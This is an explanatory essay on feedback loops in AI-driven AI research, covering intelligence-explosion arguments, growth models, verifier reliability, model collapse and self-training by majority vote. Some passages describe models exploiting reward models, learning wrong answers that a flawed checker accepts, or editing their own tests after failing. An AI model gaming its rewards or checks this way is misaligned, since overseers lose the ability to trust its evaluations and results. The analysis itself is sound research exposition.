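# Feedback loops in AI-driven AI research: what could sustain progress and what could choke it

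## How AI research feeds back into itself, and when that speeds it up

AI research and development is the work that makes AI systems more capable, including gathering data, devising training methods, writing code, running experiments and designing chips. AI systems now do part of this work, and their contributions help build the next generation of systems, which may then contribute more. This cycle is a feedback loop. Most technologies have such loops (engineers design computers with the help of computers), so the important question about AI is how strong its loop is, and in particular whether it could become strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without any increase in people, chips or money.

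### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful for practical work. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call a task together with its setting and scoring rule an environment.

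Developers also run the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a standard way of marking them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that in one of these, SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report, and its fix counts if the program then passes the project's own tests. Developers use scores like these both to describe a finished model and to decide which changes to the data, code or design to keep.

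AI research requires computing power, usually shortened to compute. Training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test research ideas, most of which fail. Inference compute runs existing models, including those that now do programming and research at the companies that built them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the other 90 per cent going to experiments. They found no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months.

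### Four loops

AI can enter this process at several points, and four of them matter most here.

In the synthetic data loop, AI models produce training material for later models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes an employee of a frontier company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built alone.

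In code and architecture search, an AI system writes many versions of a program or network design, and an automatic score determines which are kept. Anthropic gives each new version of its model Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The 52-times figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training runs, so the comparison between models on the same task is more informative.

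In the automated experiments loop, AI agents propose hypotheses, test them and act on the results. Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

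Hardware design is the slowest loop, because a better circuit layout is of no use until a factory has made the chip. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes chip designs and manufacturing processes among the things AI systems could improve for their successors.

People are still part of this feedback loop. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a process spread across many specialised tools, in which researchers pass the gains from one tool to the next, rather than the older picture of a single machine rewriting itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the process is uneven. Coding agents have become much better at building experiments, but there is limited data on how well AI can monitor and troubleshoot a large training run.

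### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea that such a loop might run away is much older than the systems that now make it practical. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument relies on repetition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes this explicit by describing one AI system that creates a second, which creates a third, and so on.

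Every machine could design a better machine, as Good supposed, without producing an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that an explosion depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail, he showed, if a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations followed.

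Chalmers mentions two other ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. But diminishing returns are the failure with the most evidence. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, the density of components on a computer chip has doubled at regular intervals for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

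A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) finds it very plausible that machine design also has diminishing returns, by analogy with chess, where extra computing power improves play less and less. The post concedes that nobody can know for sure. This doubt is enough to reject Good's word "unquestionably", but he could still be right about the outcome. Chips kept improving because the research workforce grew, and AI offers a way to enlarge that workforce without hiring anyone. The open question is whether the extra effort grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty.

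### Three things called recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for what Good described, and writers use it for at least three different things.

Anthropic uses the term "full automation of research" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with complete autonomy. The definition doesn't specify how fast the work goes. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may be able to match human researchers at equal cost while companies still employ people, because adoption is slow or regulation requires it.

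Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

In the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues adopt, an intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers recounts an old argument that shows how this could happen mathematically. Suppose that AI systems design processors, and that doubling processor speed takes two years of a designer's working time. After the first doubling, the designers themselves run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes within four years. The strict definition describes a mathematical model, since physical limits outside the model would stop any real process well short of infinity. Many writers use the term more loosely. Toner and colleagues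 use it for any scenario in which AI-driven improvements build on themselves and capabilities grow extremely rapidly.

Full automation of AI research and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. A laboratory staffed entirely by AI could slow down year after year if each advance made the next one harder to find and the laboratory's stock of chips stayed the same. Self-sustaining acceleration could also occur for a time with people still in charge, because its definition requires only that their number not grow. Anthropic makes a similar argument that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, meaning skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, each person would steer far more work than before. But the need for human review can limit this gain. At Anthropic, reviewing code became a bottleneck as Claude produced more of it.

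### Elasticity and the Jones model

To work out when a feedback loop accelerates, we first need the concept of elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. For example, if the output equals the input raised to the power 0.8, the elasticity is 0.8, and doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.74.

The output of interest is algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, *A* doubles. By one measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match the pre-training score of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose 700-fold.

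They then borrow a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Write *Ȧ* for the amount of new efficiency that research adds per year and *L* for the quantity of research labour. In its common form the model is

*Ȧ* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ gives the effect of putting more researchers on the job at once. It falls below one if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β gives the rate at which ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

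*Ȧ*/*A* = *L*^λ / *A*^β

If β is positive and the workforce stays the same size, growth slows as *A* rises. Steady growth requires research labour to keep expanding, at a rate where λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is hard to observe directly, but under steady growth it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour, which is much easier to observe.

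Research effort in AI includes more than people, so Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of human researchers, experimental compute and research inference, weighting each by its share of spending. As a rough starting point, they assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, which puts the returns to research effort, the ratio of the two growth rates, at one. If every doubling of efficiency also doubled research effort, because better AI was doing the research, progress would speed up if returns were above one and slow down if they were below it. However, the ratio is a reliable guide only while efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate, which would no longer hold if progress accelerated.

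In the Jones model, existing efficiency affects new improvements through one path. AI that does research adds a second, because higher efficiency makes AI more capable and more capable AI finds more improvements. The total elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency, *E*, is found by multiplying the elasticities along each path and then adding the results. For example, suppose the direct path has an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more efficiency raises capabilities by 2 per cent, and one per cent more capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.2 per cent. Then *E* is 0.5 + (2 × 0.2), or 0.9. If the 0.2 were 0.3 instead, *E* would be 1.1.

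The difference matters because acceleration sustains itself only when *E* exceeds one. With outside inputs fixed and *E* constant, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*E* − 1). If *E* is below one, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If *E* is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant, so *A* grows exponentially. If *E* is above one, the growth rate rises with *A*. The table shows these cases for a 1,000-fold rise in *A*, starting from a pace that would triple efficiency in a year if it held steady.

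| *E* | Growth rate after *A* has risen 1,000-fold | Time to rise 1,000-fold | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about a quarter of the starting rate | 13.6 years | growth goes on slowing |
| 1.0 | the starting rate | 6.3 years | growth stays exponential |
| 1.2 | about four times the starting rate | 3.4 years | *A* becomes infinite after 4.6 years |

The last cell shows that if *E* stays constant above one, self-sustaining acceleration always ends in an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. But there is little reason to expect *E* to stay constant. As *A* rises, human judgement, experimental compute or data may run short, which would weaken the path through AI and lower *E*. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. Their rough calibration puts the loop below the threshold at present, though strengthening.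 Once chips, data and money also accumulate, the test has to cover a network of elasticities instead of one number.

A loop needs enough strength to accelerate and a reliable signal of improvement to accelerate in the right direction, but *E* measures only strength. The equations treat anything that raises *A* as progress, which assumes that somebody can tell a real improvement from a change that merely scores well. In Anthropic's speed test, the signal comes from a clock and a set of correctness checks fixed in advance. To estimate how often Claude succeeds in everyday coding sessions, Anthropic uses another Claude as the judge. That may be good enough for following a trend. Training new models on such a judge's verdicts would be riskier, because any fault the judge missed could pass into the next generation, and would do so sooner with a higher *E*.

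## External feedback and self-reference: how to tell them apart

Feedback indicates whether a change is an improvement. It is external if the system being improved does not determine it, and self-referential if it comes from that system or a close copy. The way to tell them apart is to hold a candidate change fixed, alter the model's weights, and check whether the verdict on the candidate changes. A program's measured running time does not depend on which model wrote it. But a Claude judge may score the same program differently after Anthropic retrains Claude, so its verdict depends partly on the system it is meant to measure.

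In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) define an external signal more formally. The signal must influence which of the model's outputs the developers keep or reinforce, and the model's current behaviour must not fully determine it. To be useful, it must also carry information about the task that the training data don't already contain. Tossing a coin to decide which answers to keep would meet the first two requirements but not the third.

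This definition counts a frozen judge as external because the judge stays the same while the model changes. Stability matters. When Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier verdicts, without a fixed marking scheme, it accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses never changed. A frozen copy of the model would avoid this drift but would still make the mistakes the model made when it was copied, so independence should be measured on a scale.

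### Measuring independence

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, offer such a scale. Suppose developers select changes with one judge and then audit the result with a second grader. The first judge has a systematic bias, such as giving higher marks to longer answers. The second grader's error consists of λ times that bias, plus unrelated noise. λ is zero if the two graders' errors are unrelated, and one if the second grader is the first judge again, used in the same way. On average, the audit overstates the true gain by λ times the increase in bias. For example, if longer answers raise the first judge's marks by ten points without being any better, an audit with a λ of 0.5 will show a five-point gain that does not exist.

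The same coefficient can describe how far a verifier shares the errors of the model it checks. It may be well above zero even when the verifier comes from another company. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families accepted the same false answers. Shared errors also limit the benefit of using many judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, one of which found that nine frontier AI judges were worth about two independent votes.

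### Four properties of a signal

Independence is one of four properties that matter in a feedback signal. Fidelity is how closely the signal tracks what people actually want. Cost and delay limit how many changes a loop can test. Range is the set of tasks on which the signal works at all. The table lists nine common signals, roughly from most to least independent.

| Signal | Independence | Fidelity | Cost and delay | Range |
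|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured run time | very high | exact for speed, silent on correctness | seconds to hours | programs that run |
| Fabricated chip | very high | very high | months and large sums | hardware |
| Proof checker | very high | exact for the formal statement | usually seconds | formal mathematics and specified software |
| Prediction loss on unseen human text | high | moderate | minutes to hours | anything people write down |
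| Benchmark score | high if the answers stay secret | moderate, and falls with heavy use | minutes to days | tasks with fixed marking |
| Human judgement | high, unless models sway the judge | high where people can assess the work | minutes to weeks | nearly everything |
| Learned reward model | moderate | moderate, and falls under training | under a second | work like that which people rated |
| Another AI's verdict | low to moderate | varies with the task | seconds | nearly everything |
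| Model's own majority vote | none | only as good as its commonest answer | extra samples | questions with short answers |

A feedback signal can be highly independent and still mislead. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, can certify that a proof establishes its formal statement but not, as Gupta and Joshi note, that the statement expresses the intended problem. When one system translated its answers into formal statements and then proved them, only 84.5 per cent of the answers that passed were correct.

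Prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has a similar weakness. The text comes from people, so the model cannot influence it. But Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* points to a long-standing gap between how accurate models measure and how productive users find them. Developers can close that gap by asking users, but then they have to wait for answers. They can instead train a reward model, a network that predicts people's ratings, and query it millions of times. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, warns that a model in training can exploit a reward model, and that reward models work poorly on material unlike the examples people rated.

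More reliable feedback also applies to a narrower range of tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank feedback sources from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests and other checks that run the code, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. They also observe that self-improvement has worked best where the signal was strongest, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

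AI research needs signals from both ends of that list. Running an experiment produces a measurement, but deciding which experiments to spend compute on requires judgement. The survey cites a test in which twelve frontier models assessed 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The models overrated the proposals' soundness, and the researchers concluded that none was yet reliable enough to serve alone as a first filter.

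A feedback signal can also become less reliable as models improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no answer key that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. A developer who tests a verifier on a current model may therefore learn little about how it will perform on the next one.

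### What a verifier adds

A verifier can turn a weak model into a better one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. A verifier accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 270 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so 79 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If developers train the next model on these answers, and it learns to reproduce that mixture, accuracy rises from 30 to 79 per cent.

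A verifier that accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones does no better than a coin toss. It passes 150 right answers and 350 wrong ones, so 30 per cent of the accepted answers are right, the same share as before filtering.

The important quantity is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls *J*. The first verifier has a *J* of 0.8 and the second a *J* of zero. In the paper's mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero when *J* is positive and grows until they dominate when *J* is negative. When *J* is zero, learning has no direction. Experiments on programming tasks, with artificial errors added to the checker, also found the boundary at zero. An imperfect verifier with a positive *J* mostly slows learning.

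Real verifiers vary widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker with access to the answers rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. If those rates held for the model that is right 30 per cent of the time, all the answers accepted by the rule-based checker would be correct, compared with 52 per cent of those accepted by the AI verifier.

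These figures describe a single round, and the effect of a second depends on whether the first verifier's errors are random. If they are, a second round raises accuracy from 79 to 97 per cent. If the verifier always passes the same wrong answers, the second round removes none of them and accuracy stays at 79 per cent. Training can then make the problem worse, because the model may learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In one experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, researchers rigged a checker to reward wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6 per cent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent for a model trained with a checker that had not been rigged.

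Computing power lets developers generate and check more candidate answers, which often leads to better models. It is not itself feedback, because it has no bearing on which answers are right. If a developer generated a billion answers and passed them through the verifier that accepts half of everything, only 30 per cent of the accepted answers would be right. A shortage of compute can also slow a loop whose feedback is good. If every test of an idea occupies a company's whole cluster for a month, the loop gets twelve results a year, however trustworthy each one is.

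### The argument that a closed loop cannot improve

If outside feedback matters this much, a loop without any may be unable to improve at all. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a fully enclosed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the echoes turn into noise. The analogy alone proves nothing, but Li and colleagues supply the mathematics behind the worry, which can be set out as an argument with four premises. Let *X* stand for the facts that make answers to a task right, and *Z*ₜ for the model after *t* rounds.

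1. In a closed loop, the model *Z*ₜ generates the training data using only its own weights and random numbers that have nothing to do with the task.
2. The next model, *Z*ₜ₊₁, learns only from those data.
3. Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from.
4. A model can get better at a task only by gaining information about it.

The third premise is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Write *I*(*X*; *Z*) for the mutual information between the task and the model, meaning how much knowledge of the model reduces uncertainty about the task. The first three premises then imply that

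*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ)

Together with the earlier premises, the fourth implies that a closed loop can at best stay the same. In practice, each round would lose something because samples are finite and training is imperfect. Some experiments that train models on their own output show this decline.

The first two premises describe what a closed loop is, so developers can escape the argument by not building one. If an external signal *S* helps to select the data, the limit on the next model's information rises to

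*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ)

where the second term is whatever *S* reveals about the task that the model does not already contain. The signal need not supply any answers of its own. The model's random sampling provides variety, and the signal selects from it.

The fourth premise is false, and this matters even for loops that really are closed. Consider the number 1,022,117, which is the product of two primes. Anyone who has the number already has, in the sense of the theorem, complete information about its factors, since only one pair will do. Finding that pair still takes work, and somebody who has done the work can answer questions that they could not answer before. (The factors are 1,009 and 1,013, which takes one multiplication to check.)

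Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the difficulty to classical information theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. They propose epiplexity as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the results of three cellular automata, simple rules for repeatedly updating a row of black and white cells. One rule produced patterns so regular that there was little to learn. Another produced patterns that the models could not distinguish from noise. With the third, the models kept learning more structure as training continued. The three rules are almost equally simple, so computation can create something worth learning but is not guaranteed to. High epiplexity also does not mean that the structure is useful for a particular task.

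### Where self-checking helps and where it stops

A model may therefore contain knowledge it cannot readily use. It might recognise a good answer more reliably than it produces one, just as it is easier to check a number's factors than to find them. If so, it could generate many answers, keep those it rates highly, and train on them.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) proved when a simple form of self-improvement works. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Finding the most probable answer can take an infeasible amount of computation, but computing the probability of any given answer is easy. So the developer samples several answers, keeps the most probable one, and trains the model to give it straight away. They call this sharpening, and it provably works if the original model already gives its top answer often enough,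 a condition they call coverage. If the top answer to every question has a probability of one in 20, the coverage coefficient is 20, and in the worst case the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. For long answers the coefficient can be enormous. They also show that a method that explores unusual answers can avoid this growth in samples, but only for models with suitable mathematical structure.

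The theorem guarantees that the model will converge on its most probable answer, but not that this answer is right. When it is wrong, sharpening makes the model wrong more often. Huang and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy by experiment. Sharpening improved the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from 2024, by about 19 per cent on competition mathematics, relative to its ordinary output, and by less than 2 per cent on school arithmetic problems. In other cases, choosing from more samples made results worse, sometimes because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be very informative.

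*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much models gain from checking their own answers. It defines the generation-verification gap as the average score of a model's answers after a verifier filters or reweights them, minus the average score before. In the worked example above, the gap is 49 percentage points. When the model is its own verifier, the gap shows how much the model could improve without outside help if training captured the whole benefit.

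They sampled 128 answers to each question from several families of open models and had models grade the answers. On factual questions the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including one that answered 41 per cent correctly. This makes sense, because a model that never learned a fact cannot check it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model got about 9 per cent right and gained 17 points by filtering its own answers. The smaller models gained nothing, even though a completed grid is easy to check, so a particular model may be unable to do a check that is easy in principle.

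Repeating the process brought little further improvement. On school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for larger models as for smaller ones. The answers also became less varied, so a large batch was less likely to contain even one correct answer. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were settling on wrong answers to some questions, as one would expect from a verifier that makes the same mistakes every time. Relative to the remaining room for improvement, the gap grew with the compute used in pre-training, at least under some methods of checking, so models stronger than these, which date from 2024, may gain more before they stall. But these results don't suggest that a model could keep improving indefinitely by checking its own answers.

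### Self-play, self-written tests and majority votes

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. Self-play in Go has external feedback even though no new data enter the computer, because the rules determine who has won and no change to the program's weights can alter the result of a finished game. The rules also determine the best moves from the start, so AlphaZero computed what was already implicit in them, much as factoring 1,022,117 computes what is already implicit in the number.

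Self-play is partly self-referential because the program's opponent is a copy of itself. A win shows that the program can beat that copy, but if both have the same blind spot, their games may never expose it. The feedback also has a very narrow range. Schaul proposes to widen that range by having language models play many different games, each with its own scoring rule, but something must still judge which of those games are worth learning from.

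Tests that a model writes for its own code combine external feedback with self-reference. Running the code determines whether it passes, regardless of the model's judgment, but the model chose what to test. Suppose the model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year. It writes a calendar program on that basis, and a test that expects 29 February 1900 to exist. The program passes, though 1900 was not a leap year. The test shows only that the code matches the model's understanding of the problem, so it can catch slips in the code but not errors in that understanding.

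Self-written tests can also reject correct code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 62 per cent of the new tests were defective and rejected code known to be correct. Tests are more independent of the model if a person writes the specification, or if developers try the tests on known good and bad programs before relying on them. They lose that independence if the model can edit them after seeing its code fail.

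Majority voting is the clearest case of self-reference. The model answers the same question many times and treats its most common answer as correct, so the training signal comes entirely from its own behaviour. Huang and colleagues class it as a form of self-reward, but found that it often improved accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time. With enough samples, the vote almost always picks the right answer. But if one wrong answer comes up 40 per cent of the time, the vote almost always picks that one, and training on the result would teach the model to repeat it. In both cases, most of the benefit or harm has occurred once the model gives its majority answer nearly every time, because another vote would return the same answer.

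## Synthetic data: models that train on what models produce

Developers want synthetic data because good human text is limited and experts' time is expensive. How much the next model gains from it depends on how much outside information enters the data as it is produced. Copying another model's text adds none, each check of an answer by a program adds a little, and a recording of an expert at work can add a great deal.

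### Copies of copies

When each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, rare words and facts disappear. A finite sample of text will leave some of them out, and the next model can't learn what the sample doesn't contain. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. The models first lose the rare cases, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

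A bell curve is the simplest example, because two numbers describe it completely: the mean and the variance, which measures spread. Suppose a researcher draws 100 samples from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 samples from the new curve, and so on, discarding the old samples each time. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting, picks the curve that makes the samples most probable. It measures their spread around their own average, and since the samples lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean, it understates the variance. For *n* samples, the fitted variance is on average (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true one, a familiar bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recover as the first step of their analysis. With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent per generation:

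expected variance after *t* generations = 0.99^*t* × original variance

After 100 generations, about 37 per cent remains.

Shumailov and colleagues used the unbiased variance estimate, which divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, and proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Errors that cancel on average still shrink the variance in a typical run because they multiply. A 10 per cent loss followed by a 10 per cent gain, for example, leaves 99 per cent of the original. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

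Larger samples slow model collapse in proportion to their size. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the spread of a bell curve vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. They also calculated that if each generation only copies word frequencies, a word that occurs 1,000 times in the original text is almost certain to survive 100 generations, but a word that occurs once has only a 1 to 3 per cent chance.

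Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real Wikipedia text less accurately than the first, though still much better than OPT-125m had before this training. They also began to produce text that the first model would never have written. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each round, performance fell only slightly.

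### Keeping the original data

Those calculations assume that developers discard all the old data at every step, which they have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with keeping everything. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, then trained each later model either on its predecessor's stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The error on unseen stories rose from generation to generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, the researchers tried replacing the old stories with ever larger synthetic sets. Performance still declined, but more slowly.

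GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The later models still benefited from this fixed set of data, which their own errors could not alter.

A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, and let *c* be the first model's error. Under replacement, each generation adds another *c*, so the error after 100 generations is 100*c*. Under accumulation, the new noise in generation *i* affects only about 1/*i* of the pool. It moves the fitted line 1/*i* as far, and because the error is a squared distance, it adds *c*/*i*². The total is then at most

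*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = *c* × π²/6 ≈ 1.64*c*

however many generations follow. If the developers replace the data with ever larger synthetic sets, the terms are 1/*i* instead of 1/*i*². The error then reaches about 5.2*c* after 100 generations and keeps growing without limit.

The bell curve also does not collapse if the old data stay in the pool. Turgeman and Tirer proved that with 100 original samples in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of its true value, whereas it falls to 37 per cent after 100 generations if new data replace the old each time.

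A model's average error can stay small even as some features disappear from its output. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. They describe two research groups that disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because the rise had stopped.

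Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulating data is much closer to actual practice than replacing it. Existing text stays online after a model is trained, and frontier companies already hold large archives of human writing. They therefore expect no catastrophic rise in error. They do expect models to lose some of the rarer parts of human writing, but think it is unclear how much.

New human text also keeps arriving, mixed with model output that isn't labelled as such. In Turgeman and Tirer's model of this case, any fixed share of real data in each new batch, however small, eventually brings the fitted curve back to the true one, provided the old data stay in the pool. The estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate when more than half of each batch is real, but improvement can become arbitrarily slow as the real share shrinks below half. Eventual recovery may therefore be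 of little use to a developer who will train only ten more generations.

Dohmatob and colleagues, as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, apply a stricter standard and find that mixing real and synthetic data generally fails to prevent degradation unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the more reassuring results, because an error can stay bounded and still be higher than with real data alone.

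All these calculations assume the synthetic data is an unbiased sample of the model's output. In practice, people choose which outputs to publish, and developers choose which to keep. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that biased selection makes variance fall quickly, no matter how many samples each generation has, though keeping the old data slows the fall. So a filter that removes errors can also remove variety.

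Developers need to avoid collapse, but they also want to know whether synthetic text produces a better model for the same compute. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights. They had a model rewrite web pages, either in clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters from keywords. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no such advantage, and textbook chapters alone did notably worse than web text.

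A rewritten page carries facts from the original, whereas a chapter generated from a few keywords can contain little information that wasn't already in the generator. Kang and colleagues also found that larger generators did not necessarily produce better data than one with about 8 billion weights, which is consistent with much of the value coming from the source pages. A frontier company may gain less than the 5- to 10-fold reported, because the comparison used unfiltered web text and rewriting has some of the same effect as filtering. The experiments cover only one round of synthetic data, so they can't show how the gains would change over many rounds.

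### Rewards for correct answers

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate its data, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, can do better. The model answers each question several times, scoring one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its score minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

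A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. A model that answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time will get all 16 attempts right about 85 per cent of the time. Even early in training, many questions are too easy or too hard. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) gave a model with 4 billion weights a batch of 256 mathematics questions, and only 164 of them produced both right and wrong answers.

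Developers therefore need a steady supply of new questions near the limit of the model's ability, and a way to grade its answers. People can write questions and reference answers, but slowly. Researchers have tried having the model supply the answers, the questions, or both.

### Answers that the model chooses by vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes to train a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled 32 answers from the model and gave a point to every answer that matched the most common one. They used these points to update the model, then repeated the process.

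At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. With two of the three training sets, it about matched the peak accuracy of training on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75 per cent of the level reached by training on true answers, then fell sharply.

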